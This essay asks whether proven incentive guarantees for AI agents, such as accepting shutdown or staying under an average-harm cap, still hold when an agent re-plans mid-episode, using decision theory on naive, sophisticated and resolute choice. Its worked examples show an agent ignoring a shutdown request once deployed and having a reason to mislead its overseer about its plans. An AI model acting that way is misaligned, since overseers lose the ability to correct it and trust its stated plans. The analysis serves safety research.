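# Do policy-level incentive guarantees survive when an agent re-optimizes mid-episode?

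## What is certified, and what re-planning can change

An artificial agent that acts over many steps can choose a complete rule in advance, covering every situation that might come up, and then follow it. Or it can choose one action at a time, reconsidering after it sees what happened. Many safety theorems are about the complete rule. For example, a researcher might prove that the best rule for a given goal makes the agent accept a shutdown order, or that it leaves the agent no reason to tamper with its own reward. Whether such a proof also covers an agent that reconsiders partway through is a question about choice over time, which economists have studied since the 1950s.

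The complete rule is usually called a *policy*. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines a policy as a mapping from histories to actions, where a *history* is the record of everything the agent has done and observed so far. An *episode* is one run of the agent from start to end. A *utility function* assigns a number to each complete episode, and a policy's *expected utility* is the average of those numbers, weighted by each episode's probability under the policy. A policy is optimal *ex ante* if it has the highest expected utility when judged before the episode starts. *Re-planning* means choosing the rest of the policy again during the episode, given what the agent has observed.

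### A shutdown button with numbers

The safety property at issue is often corrigibility. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, and preserves their ability to correct it and any new agents it builds. In their test case, the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent observes their choice and acts a second time.

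Suppose, for illustration, that the agent either leaves the button alone or jams it in the first step, and either keeps working or shuts down in the last. Programmers press an unjammed button in one episode out of 1,000, and nobody can press a jammed one. Utility is 10 if the agent shuts down after a press or keeps working after no press, and 0 otherwise. Jamming the button subtracts 1. The optimal policy is corrigible. It leaves the button alone, shuts down if the programmers press it, and otherwise keeps working, for an expected utility of 10. A policy that leaves the button alone but always keeps working gets 0.999 × 10 = 9.99, and one that jams the button and keeps working gets 9.

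The agent is corrigible because of the value placed on shutdown. Soares and colleagues prove that when an agent can give up some utility to change the odds that its shutdown button is pressed, it has an incentive to prevent the press if shutdown is valued too low and to cause it if shutdown is valued too high.

In their model, the agent chooses its final action to maximise utility given the first action and the observation, rather than following a stored instruction. It chooses the first action to maximise expected utility given what it will do at the end. (This is backward induction, which solves the problem from the last choice to the first.) Although such an agent re-plans by construction, under certain conditions it provably does exactly what the best policy prescribes.

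### Four things a proof can establish

The claim "the agent accepts shutdown" is ambiguous unless we specify which policies and histories it covers. At least four versions are in use.

A *some-optimal* guarantee means that at least one optimal policy has the property. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) represent decision problems as causal diagrams, and count an agent as having an incentive to respond to a variable only if all optimal policies respond to it. "No response incentive" therefore means only that some optimal policy ignores the variable, and others may still respond to it. Their proof constructs one policy that ignores it. Their result on incentives to *control* a variable is stronger. If the diagram has no causal path from the decision through the variable to the utility, the argument holds for every policy. The framework covers a single decision, which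 can be the choice of a whole policy. A longer problem can also be fitted into it by specifying the later decisions in advance, but re-planning can change those decisions.

An *all-optimal* guarantee means that every optimal policy has the property. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives the agent five separate utilities: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The weights let the safety utilities override the task utility. In a one-round game, every optimal policy then waits for human approval, whatever the agent has observed.

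An *average* guarantee limits an expectation or a total probability over all histories. Nayebi's multi-round theorem caps the total probability that the agent acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step during the run. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, likewise call a policy beneficial if the human's expected utility is at least zero, so a beneficial policy can still lead to terrible outcomes on some histories.

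Finally, a *first-choice* guarantee covers only the agent's opening action. In the button example, "the agent does not jam the button" is a first-choice guarantee, and an agent that satisfies it may still ignore the press. A one-round theorem gives only a first-choice guarantee when the agent plays more than one round. Carey and Everitt suggest reading their single shutdown decision as a snapshot of a longer run, with a separate problem at each time step in which all earlier decisions together count as the agent's first move. The reading is fair, but it requires establishing the property again at every step.

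### Why an optimal policy stays optimal

A policy that is optimal ex ante is also optimal from every history it reaches with positive probability if four conditions hold. First, the utility function stays fixed. Second, the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Third, the agent has perfect recall, which *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) defines as remembering the succession of situations it has faced and the actions it has taken. Fourth, the world reacts to the agent's actions but not to its policy, so nothing outside the agent depends on what it *would* do at histories that never occur.

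This is Bellman's principle of optimality. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, describe it as the idea that the optimal policy solves the problem at the initial state and also at all states reachable from it. As an equation, where V\*(x) is the best total reward obtainable from state x, r(x, a) the immediate reward for action a, and x′ the random next state:

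V\*(x) = max over a of [ r(x, a) + E V\*(x′) ]

They also quote a textbook author, Denardo, who found the word "principle" misleading because the claim follows from more primitive facts. Those facts fit in a few lines. Take a policy π and a history h that it reaches with probability P(h) > 0. Every episode either passes through h or misses it, so the expected utility of π splits:

V(π) = [contribution of episodes that miss h] + P(h) · V(π | h)

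Here V(π | h) is the expected utility of π given that the agent has reached h. Suppose another continuation would do better at h by an amount g. Consider a new policy that uses this continuation from h onward and copies π everywhere else. Episodes that miss h are unchanged, and so is P(h), since the two policies are the same before h. The new policy therefore beats π ex ante by P(h) · g, so π was not optimal. Piccione and Rubinstein use the same split in a proof, and they cite the two-way version as a well-known result. It says that with perfect recall, a policy is optimal if and only if it is time-consistent, meaning that the agent never reaches a point where a different continuation would be better.

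A re-planner starts with an optimal policy, and at each later history h it may replace the rest of that policy with another continuation. This doesn't change the value at h, because the old continuation was already optimal there and the agent only switches to another optimal one. The ex ante value therefore stays the same after every replacement, so the agent's actual behaviour, taken over all histories, is itself an ex ante optimal policy.

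But it may not be the optimal policy that the proof was about. Cohen and Elliott (2009), in *Time consistency and moving horizons in risk measures*, define time consistency in a way that allows for this. An agent chooses a policy afresh at each time, and its choices are time-consistent when the policy chosen at each time has the same value, at that time, as the one the agent ends up carrying out. The two policies can still prescribe different actions. Cohen and Elliott show that optimal choices are always time-consistent exactly when the values obey a monotonicity condition: if two policies agree up to some time, and one is at least as good from then on, it must also be at least as good judged from any earlier time. Values that come from Bellman's equation satisfy this condition.

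So only a property that all optimal policies share is sure to survive re-planning. Suppose both final actions in the button example are worth 10 after a press. "Leave the button alone and shut down if they press it" is still optimal, so a some-optimal proof of corrigibility is correct. But "leave the button alone and ignore a press" is also optimal. An agent that re-plans after the press faces a tie, and the proof doesn't determine how the agent breaks it. An all-optimal guarantee carries over to the re-planner. An average guarantee also carries over if every optimal policy meets it, but it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular history.

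The words "positive probability" also matter, because if the agent is certain that no shutdown request will come, a policy that would ignore one has the same expected utility as a policy that would obey it. Carey and Everitt distinguish obedience "on distribution", which requires the agent to shut down only for requests that occur with positive probability under the policy, from a stronger kind that requires it to shut down even when an experimenter forces a request into the model from outside. Maximising expected utility cannot by itself secure more than the weaker kind.

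### Near-optimal policies and rare requests

Trained agents are at best nearly optimal, and here the baseline result weakens fast. Say that π falls short of the best policy by at most e. By the same split, improving the continuation at h by g raises the ex ante value by P(h) · g, and that gain cannot exceed e. Hence

g ≤ e / P(h)

The bound is tight for common histories and very loose for rare ones. With e = 0.01 and P(h) = 0.001, the shortfall at h can reach 10.

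The button example reaches this limit. The policy that ignores the button is worth 9.99, only 0.01 below the optimum, but after a press it collects 0 when 10 was available. Re-planning would fix this. If the payoffs after a press are reversed, so that continuing to work is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 0, the obedient policy is the one worth 9.99. A designer could then truthfully certify it as both corrigible and within 0.01 of the optimum. But after a press, an agent that re-plans gains 10 by refusing to shut down, even though obedience lowered its expected value by only 0.01 at the start. This is the normal case, because overseers who are reasonably happy with an agent will seldom try to shut it down.

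The same division weakens average guarantees. If a guarantee caps the total probability of failure at 1% and requests arrive in 0.1% of episodes, the agent can fail at every request without violating it.

Nayebi's theorem for many rounds shows how severe this can get. It allows the planner to be slightly suboptimal and bounds the total probability of failure by the size of the errors times some constants. One constant is the sum of γ⁻ᵗ over the rounds t, where γ is the discount factor, the weight of each round relative to the one before. Because of discounting, a mistake in a late round barely affects the ex ante total, just like a mistake in a rare history. The theorem also assumes that each of three safety margins is larger than 2Bγ/(1−γ), where B is the maximum size of one round's total utility. The smallest margin is less than the weight on avoiding irreversible effects, and B is more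 than four times that weight, so the assumption can hold only if γ is below 1/9. With γ that low, the sum grows more than ninefold with each added round and passes 380 million by the tenth. As stated, the guarantee gives a meaningful bound only for short runs, with agents that care very little about the next round and make extremely small errors.

### Where the proof can fail

Each condition has a specific role in the exchange at h. One role is to ensure that a change at h affects nothing elsewhere. This fails under a limit on average harm over all episodes, because what the agent may do at h then depends on what it would have done at histories that did not occur. It also fails if the agent forgets.

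The standard case of forgetting is Piccione and Rubinstein's absent-minded driver, who passes two exits and cannot tell which one he is at. His payoff is 0 if he leaves at the first exit, 4 if he leaves at the second, and 1 if he drives past both. If he continues with probability p at each exit, his expected payoff is 4p(1−p) + p², which is highest at p = 2/3, with value 4/3. Under that plan, when he reaches an exit he believes with probability 0.6 that it is the first. Given that belief, he would rather continue with probability 1/3, although his preferences have not changed and he always knew he would reach an exit. The only plan he would not want to revise is to continue with probability 4/9, which has an ex ante expected payoff of about 1.19. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that planning and acting involve different considerations but are not inconsistent.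 The dispute is still open. Milano and Perea (2024), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, model the driver's uncertainty about time differently and get a continuation probability of about 0.53.

A policy-level guarantee also assumes that the rest of the world stays fixed while the policy changes. That assumption fails if something in the world has predicted the policy. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, study agents whose environment contains hidden information about them. For an agent that treats its own choices as evidence about that information, they find two natural theories, one that uses the next action as evidence and one that uses the whole future policy. In this setting, judging actions differs from judging policies, even for an agent with perfect memory.

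Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* describes a case in which choosing a whole plan and choosing one step at a time give different answers under causal decision theory, which evaluates a choice by its effects alone. A predictor puts $100 in a box if and only if she foresees that the agent will take just that box. The agent can take only that box, take it along with a second, empty box, or let a coin decide. It then bets on whether she foresaw its choice. The only whole plan it can rationally choose is to toss the coin and bet that she was wrong, which yields $75 on average. If it instead chooses one step at a time, on the version of the theory that Schwarz examines, it abandons that plan, takes the one box, bets that she was right, and collects $125.

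Bayesian updating is needed only so that V(π | h) uses the same probabilities for what follows h as the ex ante calculation did. An agent that revises its beliefs by some other rule can find a change of policy that is an improvement at h but was not one ex ante.

The remaining condition, a fixed utility function, can fail without anyone tampering with the agent, because of how the agent weighs near rewards against distant ones. Lattimore and Hutter cite the finding that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but reverse the preference once the 30 days have passed. They prove that plans stay stable in every environment exactly when the weights the agent uses later are proportional to the weights it gave those same future steps at the start. A fixed lifetime and the usual geometric discounting both meet this requirement, but a horizon that moves forward with the agent does not.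 In their example, an agent that looks two steps ahead can collect a reward now or wait one step for a larger one. It waits, planning to collect at the next step, but then faces the same choice and waits again, so it never collects and its total reward is zero.

A guarantee about that agent's plans would be true but useless. *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* (2021) notes that a globally optimal plan for a time-inconsistent problem is optimal only at the initial time and state, and recommends consistent plans for an agent that has to keep re-evaluating on a human's behalf. Some evidence suggests that inconsistency also lowers performance. In *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), a time-consistent agent outscored a time-inconsistent one in 33 of 50 Atari games, with three training runs per game, even though both agents received the time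 step as an input. What an agent with shifting preferences does depends on whether it foresees the shift and whether it can carry out its first plan anyway.

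## Three ways of choosing over time: naive, sophisticated and resolute

A plan that was best at the start may no longer look best halfway through. Economists and philosophers call an agent *naive* if it then drops the plan, *sophisticated* if it saw the change coming and planned around it, and *resolute* if it carries out the original plan anyway. All three can have the same preferences and agree on which policy is best ex ante, but only the resolute agent is sure to follow it.

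### Strotz, Ulysses and the potential addict

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, described the first two types. He imagined a consumer who spreads a fixed stock of goods over time and knows everything that will happen. Strotz argued that whether the consumer keeps to his plan when he is free to reconsider it depends on why he gives some dates more weight than others. If he looks forward to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, that reason is as strong in June as in August. But if a date counts for less because it is far away, its weight changes as it approaches, and the best plan generally changes too. The exception is a constant rate of discount, which Strotz called the "harmony case".

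A consumer who doesn't notice the problem keeps abandoning his plans, and typically becomes a spendthrift. One who does notice has two options, according to Strotz. He can *precommit*, by removing his later options or arranging a penalty for his future self. Or he can plan *consistently*, which means rejecting every plan he would not follow through on and choosing the best of the rest.

Strotz opened his paper with the story of Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens sing but feared their song would lure him into danger. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to tighten the ropes if he begged for release. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) treats this as an extreme form of precommitment, because it removes the ability to deviate instead of just making deviation less attractive. Strotz thought people would precommit more often if they knew the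 future, but because they don't, they will also pay to keep their options open.

The third type is easiest to see in an example that the economist Peter Hammond published in 1976. Lotito works through it for all three agents in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*. Someone is deciding whether to try an addictive drug. He would most like to take it for a while and then stop. His second choice is never to start, and the worst outcome is addiction. But once he has started, he will prefer to continue. If he is naive, he starts, intending to stop, and becomes an addict. If he is sophisticated, he predicts this and never starts. If he is resolute, he starts and then stops as planned, although by then he would rather continue.

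The definitions also apply to any decision tree, which is a diagram of choice points and chance events that ends in outcomes. A plan specifies what to do at every choice point the agent could reach by following it.

- A naive agent ranks the plans still open to it at each choice point, by its preferences at that point, and takes the first step of the best one.
- A sophisticated agent starts from the last choice points and works out what it will prefer there. It rules out every plan that requires something else, does the same for earlier points, and adopts the best plan that remains.
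- A resolute agent ranks all plans at the start and adopts the best. At each later point it does what that plan prescribes, even if it now ranks another continuation higher.

The philosopher Edward McClennen worked out the theory of resolute choice in a 1990 book. In the drug example, resoluteness looks like willpower and the person's tastes change, but an agent with stable preferences can face the same conflict.

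### An overseer who decides whether to deploy

Suppose an overseer deploys an agent only if she expects it to comply with a shutdown request. If she doesn't deploy it, the agent gets 0. If she does, a request comes with probability 0.2. The agent gets 10 if no request comes, 4 if it complies with a request, and 9 if it ignores one. These payoffs stay the same throughout.

The complying policy is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8. A deployed agent that ignores requests would average 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 9 = 9.8, but an accurate overseer never deploys it, so that policy is worth 0. Complying is therefore the best policy before deployment. But by the time a request arrives, the agent has already been deployed, and it is choosing between 4 for complying and 9 for ignoring the request.

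The baseline proof assumed that changing the policy at one history leaves everything before it unchanged. Here the overseer reacts to the policy, so changing what the agent would do after a request also changes whether she deploys the agent. The best policy ex ante therefore includes a step that is not the best choice when the agent reaches it.

A naive agent plans to comply. If the overseer judges it by that plan, she deploys it, but when a request comes, the agent re-plans and ignores her. It averages 9.8. The agent didn't lie, because it did plan to comply at the time. So an overseer who reads an agent's plan correctly, even from its internal reasoning, may still be wrong about what it will do.

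A sophisticated agent knows that it would ignore a request, so it doesn't count compliance among the plans it can carry out. An accurate overseer also knows this and doesn't deploy the agent, so the agent gets 0. The agent would give up anything less than 8.8 for a reliable way to bind itself to comply. If it can't bind itself but can mislead the overseer about its plan, it has a reason to do so.

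A resolute agent plans to comply and does so when the request comes. The table shows average payoffs for agents that cannot bind themselves or disguise their plans.

| Agent | Overseer reads its current plan | Overseer predicts its behaviour | Response to a request if deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 9.8 | 0 | Ignores it |
| Sophisticated | 0 | 0 | Ignores it |
| Resolute | 8.8 | 8.8 | Complies |

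A resolute agent keeps to the plan it adopted, even if that plan is unsafe. Suppose the overseer predicts the agent's response correctly with probability q. Complying is then worth 8.8q and ignoring is worth 9.8(1 − q), so complying is the better plan only if q is above about 0.53. If the overseer is less accurate than that, a resolute agent plans to ignore requests and does so. An agent that first makes a plan after deployment also resolves to ignore requests, however accurate the overseer was, because it compares 8.8 with 9.8.

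Binding oneself does not always help when somebody is predicting the choice, either. In the example with the boxes and the bet, the agent did better by choosing one step at a time than by choosing a whole plan. Schwarz concludes that an agent in that position should not bind its later choice even if it could. Control over both choices makes it likely that the predictor has left the agent with worse options. In the deployment example, the overseer rewards the agent for being bound, so the agent does better if it is bound.

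### Hammond's principle and its critics

Hammond's own view counts against the resolute agent, because he holds that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. Decision theorists call this principle *consequentialism* (in a narrower sense than the ethical theory of that name). In lecture slides, Hammond (2022) defines behaviour at a choice point as a function of the rest of the tree alone, regardless of the agent's plans or intentions. After a shutdown request, the rest of the tree contains a 4 and a 9, so the agent should take the 9.

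Hammond used the principle to defend expected utility theory. Lotito sets out an example from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa that shows how the argument works. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. If you draw an orange ball, you get a fixed prize. If you draw a white one, you choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble that pays $5 million with probability 10/11 and nothing otherwise.

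If the orange prize is also $1 million, planning to take the certain million guarantees $1 million whichever ball is drawn. Many people prefer that to a plan with a 1% risk of getting nothing. If the orange prize is zero, the choice is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, and many people prefer the second. People with both preferences make a plan for a white ball that depends on the orange prize. But once they have drawn a white ball, they can no longer get the orange prize. If they consider only what can still happen, they choose the same thing in both cases and so abandon their plan in one of them.

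These people violate the *independence axiom*, which requires that if you prefer A to B, you also prefer a chance of A to the same chance of B when the gambles are otherwise identical. Etchart-Vincent (2002) states the general result in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*. Suppose an agent has complete, transitive and continuous preferences, treats a gamble in several stages like the equivalent gamble in one, and follows Hammond's principle. Then it is dynamically consistent in every tree if and only if its preferences satisfy independence. Independence, together with the other assumptions, makes the agent an expected utility maximiser.

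The agent in the deployment example maximises expected utility and still can't follow its best plan, but this doesn't contradict the theorem. *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond, 2022) considers trees whose chance events have probabilities fixed in advance, while the probability of deployment depends on what the agent would do later. Hammond's principle still applies after the request, and it still recommends ignoring the request. The theorem doesn't guarantee that an agent who follows the principle can carry out its best plan.

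The economist Mark Machina rejected the principle in 1989. In his view, a risk that someone has taken is still relevant after it has been "consumed" without materialising. A person who draws a white ball has still faced an 89% chance of drawing an orange one. Machina's agent keeps that chance in the calculation and compares the same two complete gambles as before the draw, so it carries out its plan. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) supports Machina's side by arguing that if an agent cares about risk for its own sake, and not just about outcomes, its choices over time don't show that it is irrational.

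Lotito treats Machina's agent and McClennen's resolute agent as substantially the same, and in the urn example they are. They can choose differently when an overseer is predicting the choice. Suppose a deployed agent receives a request and puts the 80% chance of no request back into the calculation. Complying is then worth 8.8 and ignoring is worth 9.8, so it still ignores the request. For an expected utility maximiser, adding the same past risk to both options never changes their order. The agent complies only if it also takes into account that a policy of ignoring requests would have kept it from being deployed. McClennen's agent does this by following the plan it adopted before the overseer's decision.

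McClennen split Hammond's principle into separate conditions, which makes it easier to see what each kind of agent gives up. Verbeek, in *Justifying Rational Choice*, explains three of them:

- *Dynamic consistency*: if a plan is acceptable at the start, its continuation is acceptable later.
- *Separability*: the agent chooses at each point as it would if the rest of the tree were a brand-new problem.
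- *Normal-form coincidence*: the agent aims for the same outcome whether it settles the whole plan with one choice or makes the choices one by one.

The naive agent violates dynamic consistency because it departs from its plan, and the resolute agent violates separability. The sophisticated agent violates normal-form coincidence: it would comply and get 8.8 if it could choose its whole policy once and irrevocably, but it gets 0 when it chooses step by step. A proof about the best complete policy assumes the single irrevocable choice, so it doesn't describe a sophisticated agent that re-plans.

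Authors use the term "dynamic consistency" differently. McClennen and Etchart-Vincent agree about how the sophisticated agent behaves, but McClennen counts it as consistent because it does what it planned, while Etchart-Vincent counts it as inconsistent because it doesn't carry out the plan it ranked highest. The definition used for the baseline proof concerns whether an agent has reasons to depart from the best initial plan. Under that definition, the inconsistency lies in the preferences, and the naive, sophisticated and resolute types are different ways of dealing with it.

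McClennen defends resoluteness by arguing that resolute agents end up better off. Lotito illustrates this with agents that prefer $2,400 for certain to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, but also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. They can take a gamble that pays $2,401 with probability 34% and $1 otherwise, or turn it down for a 34% chance of choosing between the certain $2,400 and the 33/34 chance of $2,500. A naive agent turns the gamble down, planning to try for the $2,500, but takes the $2,400 if it gets that far. Whatever happens, it ends up $1 worse off than if it had taken the gamble. A sophisticated agent takes the gamble. Only the resolute agent gets the 33% chance of $2,500, which all three ranked first.

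### Acting against present preferences

One objection to resolute choice is that it is irrational, because the agent acts against its own preferences. When the request comes, the agent prefers 9 to 4, yet it complies and takes the 4, even though complying can't affect the overseer's past decision.

McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier answer that rationality applies first to ways of deliberating and only then to single actions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their view, a rational agent follows the method of deliberation that best serves its concerns, even when that method requires an action that doesn't best serve them. An agent that always takes the best available action gets 0 from an accurate overseer, while one that keeps to good plans gets 8.8.

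Verbeek reports the philosopher David Velleman's reply that picking a method of choice because it is successful is itself a choice, which the agent needs some method to make. If the agent uses the method it is evaluating, the argument for that method is circular. Velleman therefore thinks that success is the wrong test of a method of choice, although it may be the right test of an action. Verbeek largely accepts the criticism and concludes that any of the three methods can be acceptable, depending on the circumstances.

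The circularity is a problem for an agent that wants to justify its own way of choosing, but not for a designer. A designer can decide to build a resolute agent because resolute agents get deployed and comply, and that decision doesn't itself rely on resolute choice. This leaves open whether an agent that can reflect on its own reasoning would see any reason to stay resolute.

Bermúdez, in *Pitfalls for realistic decision theory*, objects that resolute choice brings two jobs of decision theory, assessing choices and guiding them, into conflict. In the deployment example, someone assessing the whole episode can approve of complying because the plan was worth 8.8. But the agent needs guidance after the request, when the only payoffs left are 4 and 9.

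The philosopher Michael Bratman defends a more limited resoluteness. He thinks there is a general rational pressure to stick to a plan with nothing wrong with it, and that an agent should consider how it will see its choice when the plan is finished. This works well for temptation. Someone who keeps putting off saving for retirement will regret it, which gives him a reason to keep to his savings plan now. But it doesn't help in the overseer case, because an agent that ignores the request finishes with 9 and has nothing to regret, while one that complies may well regret losing 5. The case is closer to Kavka's toxin puzzle, where a person gains from intending to drink an unpleasant toxin but not from drinking it. Philosophers largely agree that one should resist temptation, but they disagree about whether one should drink the toxin.

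In later work Bratman suggests that adopting a plan can put rational pressure on an agent's preferences. An agent that comes to prefer what it planned can follow the plan without acting against its preferences. Rabinowicz (1995), in *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too*, proposes a middle position he calls "wise choice". A wise agent looks ahead like a sophisticated one, but allows for the possibility that adopting a plan will change its later preferences. Rabinowicz argues that foresight and resoluteness seem to conflict only because each side makes an assumption it doesn't need. He rejects separability, which defenders of sophisticated choice assume, and the assumption by defenders of resolute choice that choosing step by step must match choosing a whole plan at once.

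In the deployment example, a wise agent would ask whether planning to comply will make it prefer to comply. If so, it can carry out the plan, and an accurate overseer will deploy the agent. If not, it is in the same position as the sophisticated agent. This seems the most useful way to treat the objection, because it replaces a dispute about rationality with a factual question about the agent. The plan must also raise the value the agent places on complying, relative to ignoring, by at least 5, and this change must last until the request arrives. A designer can't assume that making a plan will shift an agent's preferences this far.

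### Cooperation between successive selves

Strotz compared a person over time to a family of brothers. The oldest controls the estate, and each year he dies and the next oldest takes over. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, bases his account of resoluteness on the same idea. He treats the agent at each choice point as a separate self that controls only the next step and leaves the rest to later selves. On his account, choice is sophisticated when the selves don't cooperate and resolute when they cooperate in any way, the most extreme being to obey the first self in everything.

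Jaffray admits that the fundamental problem is explaining why later selves should cooperate. He answers that selves of the same agent have some interests in common and can't hide their intentions from one another. He then proposes avoiding *dominated* strategies as a goal they could share. A strategy is dominated if some other available strategy never does worse and sometimes does better.

His main example shows how a sophisticated agent can miss that goal. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent dislikes unknown odds, so it would rather bet on red than on either black or yellow, even if those bets pay slightly more. With $1 as the small premium, it can accept a bet now that pays $101 if a coin lands heads and the ball is black, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is yellow, and $1 otherwise. The chance of winning this bet is one third,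 whatever the mix of balls. Or it can wait for the coin toss and then choose a colour. Red pays $100 or nothing. The alternative, black after heads and yellow after tails, pays $102 or $2.

Waiting and then betting on black after heads or yellow after tails beats the immediate bet by $1, whatever happens. But after heads, the agent would face a bet on black with unknown odds, so it would choose red instead. After tails, it would choose red over yellow for the same reason. A sophisticated agent predicts this, so it treats waiting as a bet on red and takes the immediate bet. It ends up with a dominated strategy because it can't rely on its later selves to follow the better plan.

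Other people can exploit an agent that re-plans in this way. Cheng (2021), in *Ambiguous Persuasion under Dynamic Consistency*, describes a voter choosing between a familiar policy and a new one. The new policy is better in one of two equally likely states and worse in the other, and on balance the voter prefers it. A politician wants him to keep the familiar policy. If she provides evidence whose reliability he knows, she can get him to keep it at most three-quarters of the time. If she instead commits to revealing the true state without specifying which message stands for which state, the voter cannot tell how likely each state is, whatever message he gets. He judges each policy by its worst case, so he always keeps the familiar one. Cheng proves that if both judge by the worst case and the voter sticks to the plan he made before the message, the politician gains nothing from ambiguity.

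Cooperation between selves makes the best plan harder to compute. Dynamic programming, the method behind Bellman's equation, solves each part of the tree separately and works backwards from the end. This requires separability, which resolute choice gives up. In Jaffray's example, the right bet after heads depends on what the agent can bet on after tails. If yellow is available there, black and yellow together have known odds. If black is the alternative to red after both heads and tails, the odds stay unknown, and the agent's best plan (once the immediate bet is also replaced by one that pays nothing) is likely to be red both times. The best choice after heads can therefore change even when the options there stay the same, which an algorithm that solves the heads branch separately can't take into account.

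The agent could compare all complete strategies at the start instead, but their number grows too quickly. A tree with 30 yes-or-no choice points has more than a billion combinations of choices. To avoid comparing them all, Jaffray first assigns positive probabilities to all the possible events and uses dynamic programming to find the strategy with the highest expected gain. That strategy can't be dominated, because a strategy that dominated it would have a higher expected gain. He repeats this with different probabilities to get a manageable list of undominated strategies. The probabilities are only used to generate candidates and don't have to match the agent's beliefs.

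One way for the selves to use this list is what Jaffray calls *justifiable choice*. Each self promises to take only steps that belong to at least one undominated strategy, and chooses among those steps as a sophisticated agent would. This protects the agent from money pumps, in which the agent pays to return to an earlier position, and from paying to avoid information. But the agent may combine steps from different strategies on the list, and Jaffray shows that the combination can be dominated.

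With *unlimited cooperation*, the agent also works backwards through the tree, but at each point it considers only continuations taken whole from a strategy on the list, and it picks among them by its real preferences at that point. The resulting strategy is always undominated, though it may not be the one the first self liked best.

Jaffray thinks it unrealistic to expect later selves to accept arbitrarily large sacrifices, so he also describes *limited cooperation*, in which each self rejects any continuation that is more than a fixed amount worse than the best one it could enforce. The procedure can then fail, because every strategy on the list may include a continuation that some self rejects.

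The idea also applies when an overseer predicts the agent, though Jaffray's trees contain no such overseer. Against an accurate overseer, a policy of complying yields 10 or 4 and a policy of ignoring requests yields 0 either way, so ignoring is dominated. To avoid the dominated policy, the self that receives the request must give up 5. If it will accept that loss, the overseer can deploy the agent and rely on it to comply, but if it will accept a loss of at most 4, the agent gets 0. Making requests rarer doesn't help, because it lowers the expected loss from complying as judged at the start, while the self that receives a request still has to give up 5.

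## A safety limit that holds only on average: Haviv's example

In the deployment example, re-planning undid the agent's best plan because an overseer's decision depended on that plan. A limit on average harm can also make re-planning undo the best plan, even when nobody is predicting anything. The agent's behaviour can break the limit even if its preferences stay fixed, it remembers everything, it updates its beliefs correctly, and it respects the limit every time it plans.

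The standard model for such limits is the *constrained Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, a reward for each step, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds a cost for each step and a cap on the expected total cost or on its long-run average. Among the policies that stay under the cap, the agent looks for the one with the highest expected reward. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, mention a wireless transmitter that uses as little power as possible while keeping its average delay below a bound. If the cost is 1 in bad states and 0 elsewhere, the cap limits the expected frequency of bad states. Because the cap applies only to an average, some episodes may go well over it.

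### The choice at state y

Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, showed that the only optimal policy for such a problem can violate Bellman's principle, which requires an optimal policy to stay optimal at every state it reaches. Chong and colleagues work through his example. The cap on the frequency of bad states is 0.125. With probability 0.5, the agent enters a group of states called chain 1, which it can never leave. Otherwise it reaches state y, where it makes the only choice in the problem. Action a leads permanently to chain 2, and action b leads permanently to chain 3.

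| Destination | Reward per step | Frequency of bad states |
|---|---|---|
| Chain 1 (by chance) | 0 | 0.2 |
| Chain 2 (action a) | 10 | 0.05 |
| Chain 3 (action b) | 20 | 0.1 |

The figure for chain 2 is the highest that permits action a. At the start, a policy that takes action b has an expected frequency of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15, which exceeds the cap. A policy that takes action a has an expected frequency of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125, which just meets the cap. The optimal policy therefore takes action a.

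Now suppose the agent reaches y and solves the problem again with the same cap. It can no longer enter chain 1. Action b gives a bad-state frequency of 0.1, below the cap of 0.125, and twice the reward of a, so the agent takes b. It does this every time it reaches y, so its expected frequency of bad states over all episodes is 0.15, a fifth above the cap. A proof that the optimal policy meets the cap is correct but doesn't apply to this agent, because the agent doesn't follow that policy.

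The baseline proof doesn't apply, because under a cap a better continuation must also be permissible, and whether b is permissible depends on what happens in chain 1. The example works only if the agent cannot leave the chain it is in. Yu and colleagues exclude Haviv's case by assuming that there is an optimal policy whose long-run reward and cost don't depend on where the agent starts.

### Carrying the cap forward

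The repair comes from splitting the expected frequency in the same way as expected utility. Let p be the probability of reaching y, w the frequency of bad states in episodes that miss y, and v the frequency after y. The overall frequency is (1 − p)w + pv. If this must not exceed a cap c, then

v ≤ (c − (1 − p)w) / p

In Haviv's example the right-hand side, the *residual cap* at y, is (0.125 − 0.5 × 0.2) / 0.5 = 0.05. It is lower than the original cap of 0.125 because chain 1 uses 0.2. A cap of 0.05 rules out b, so re-solving at y gives a again.

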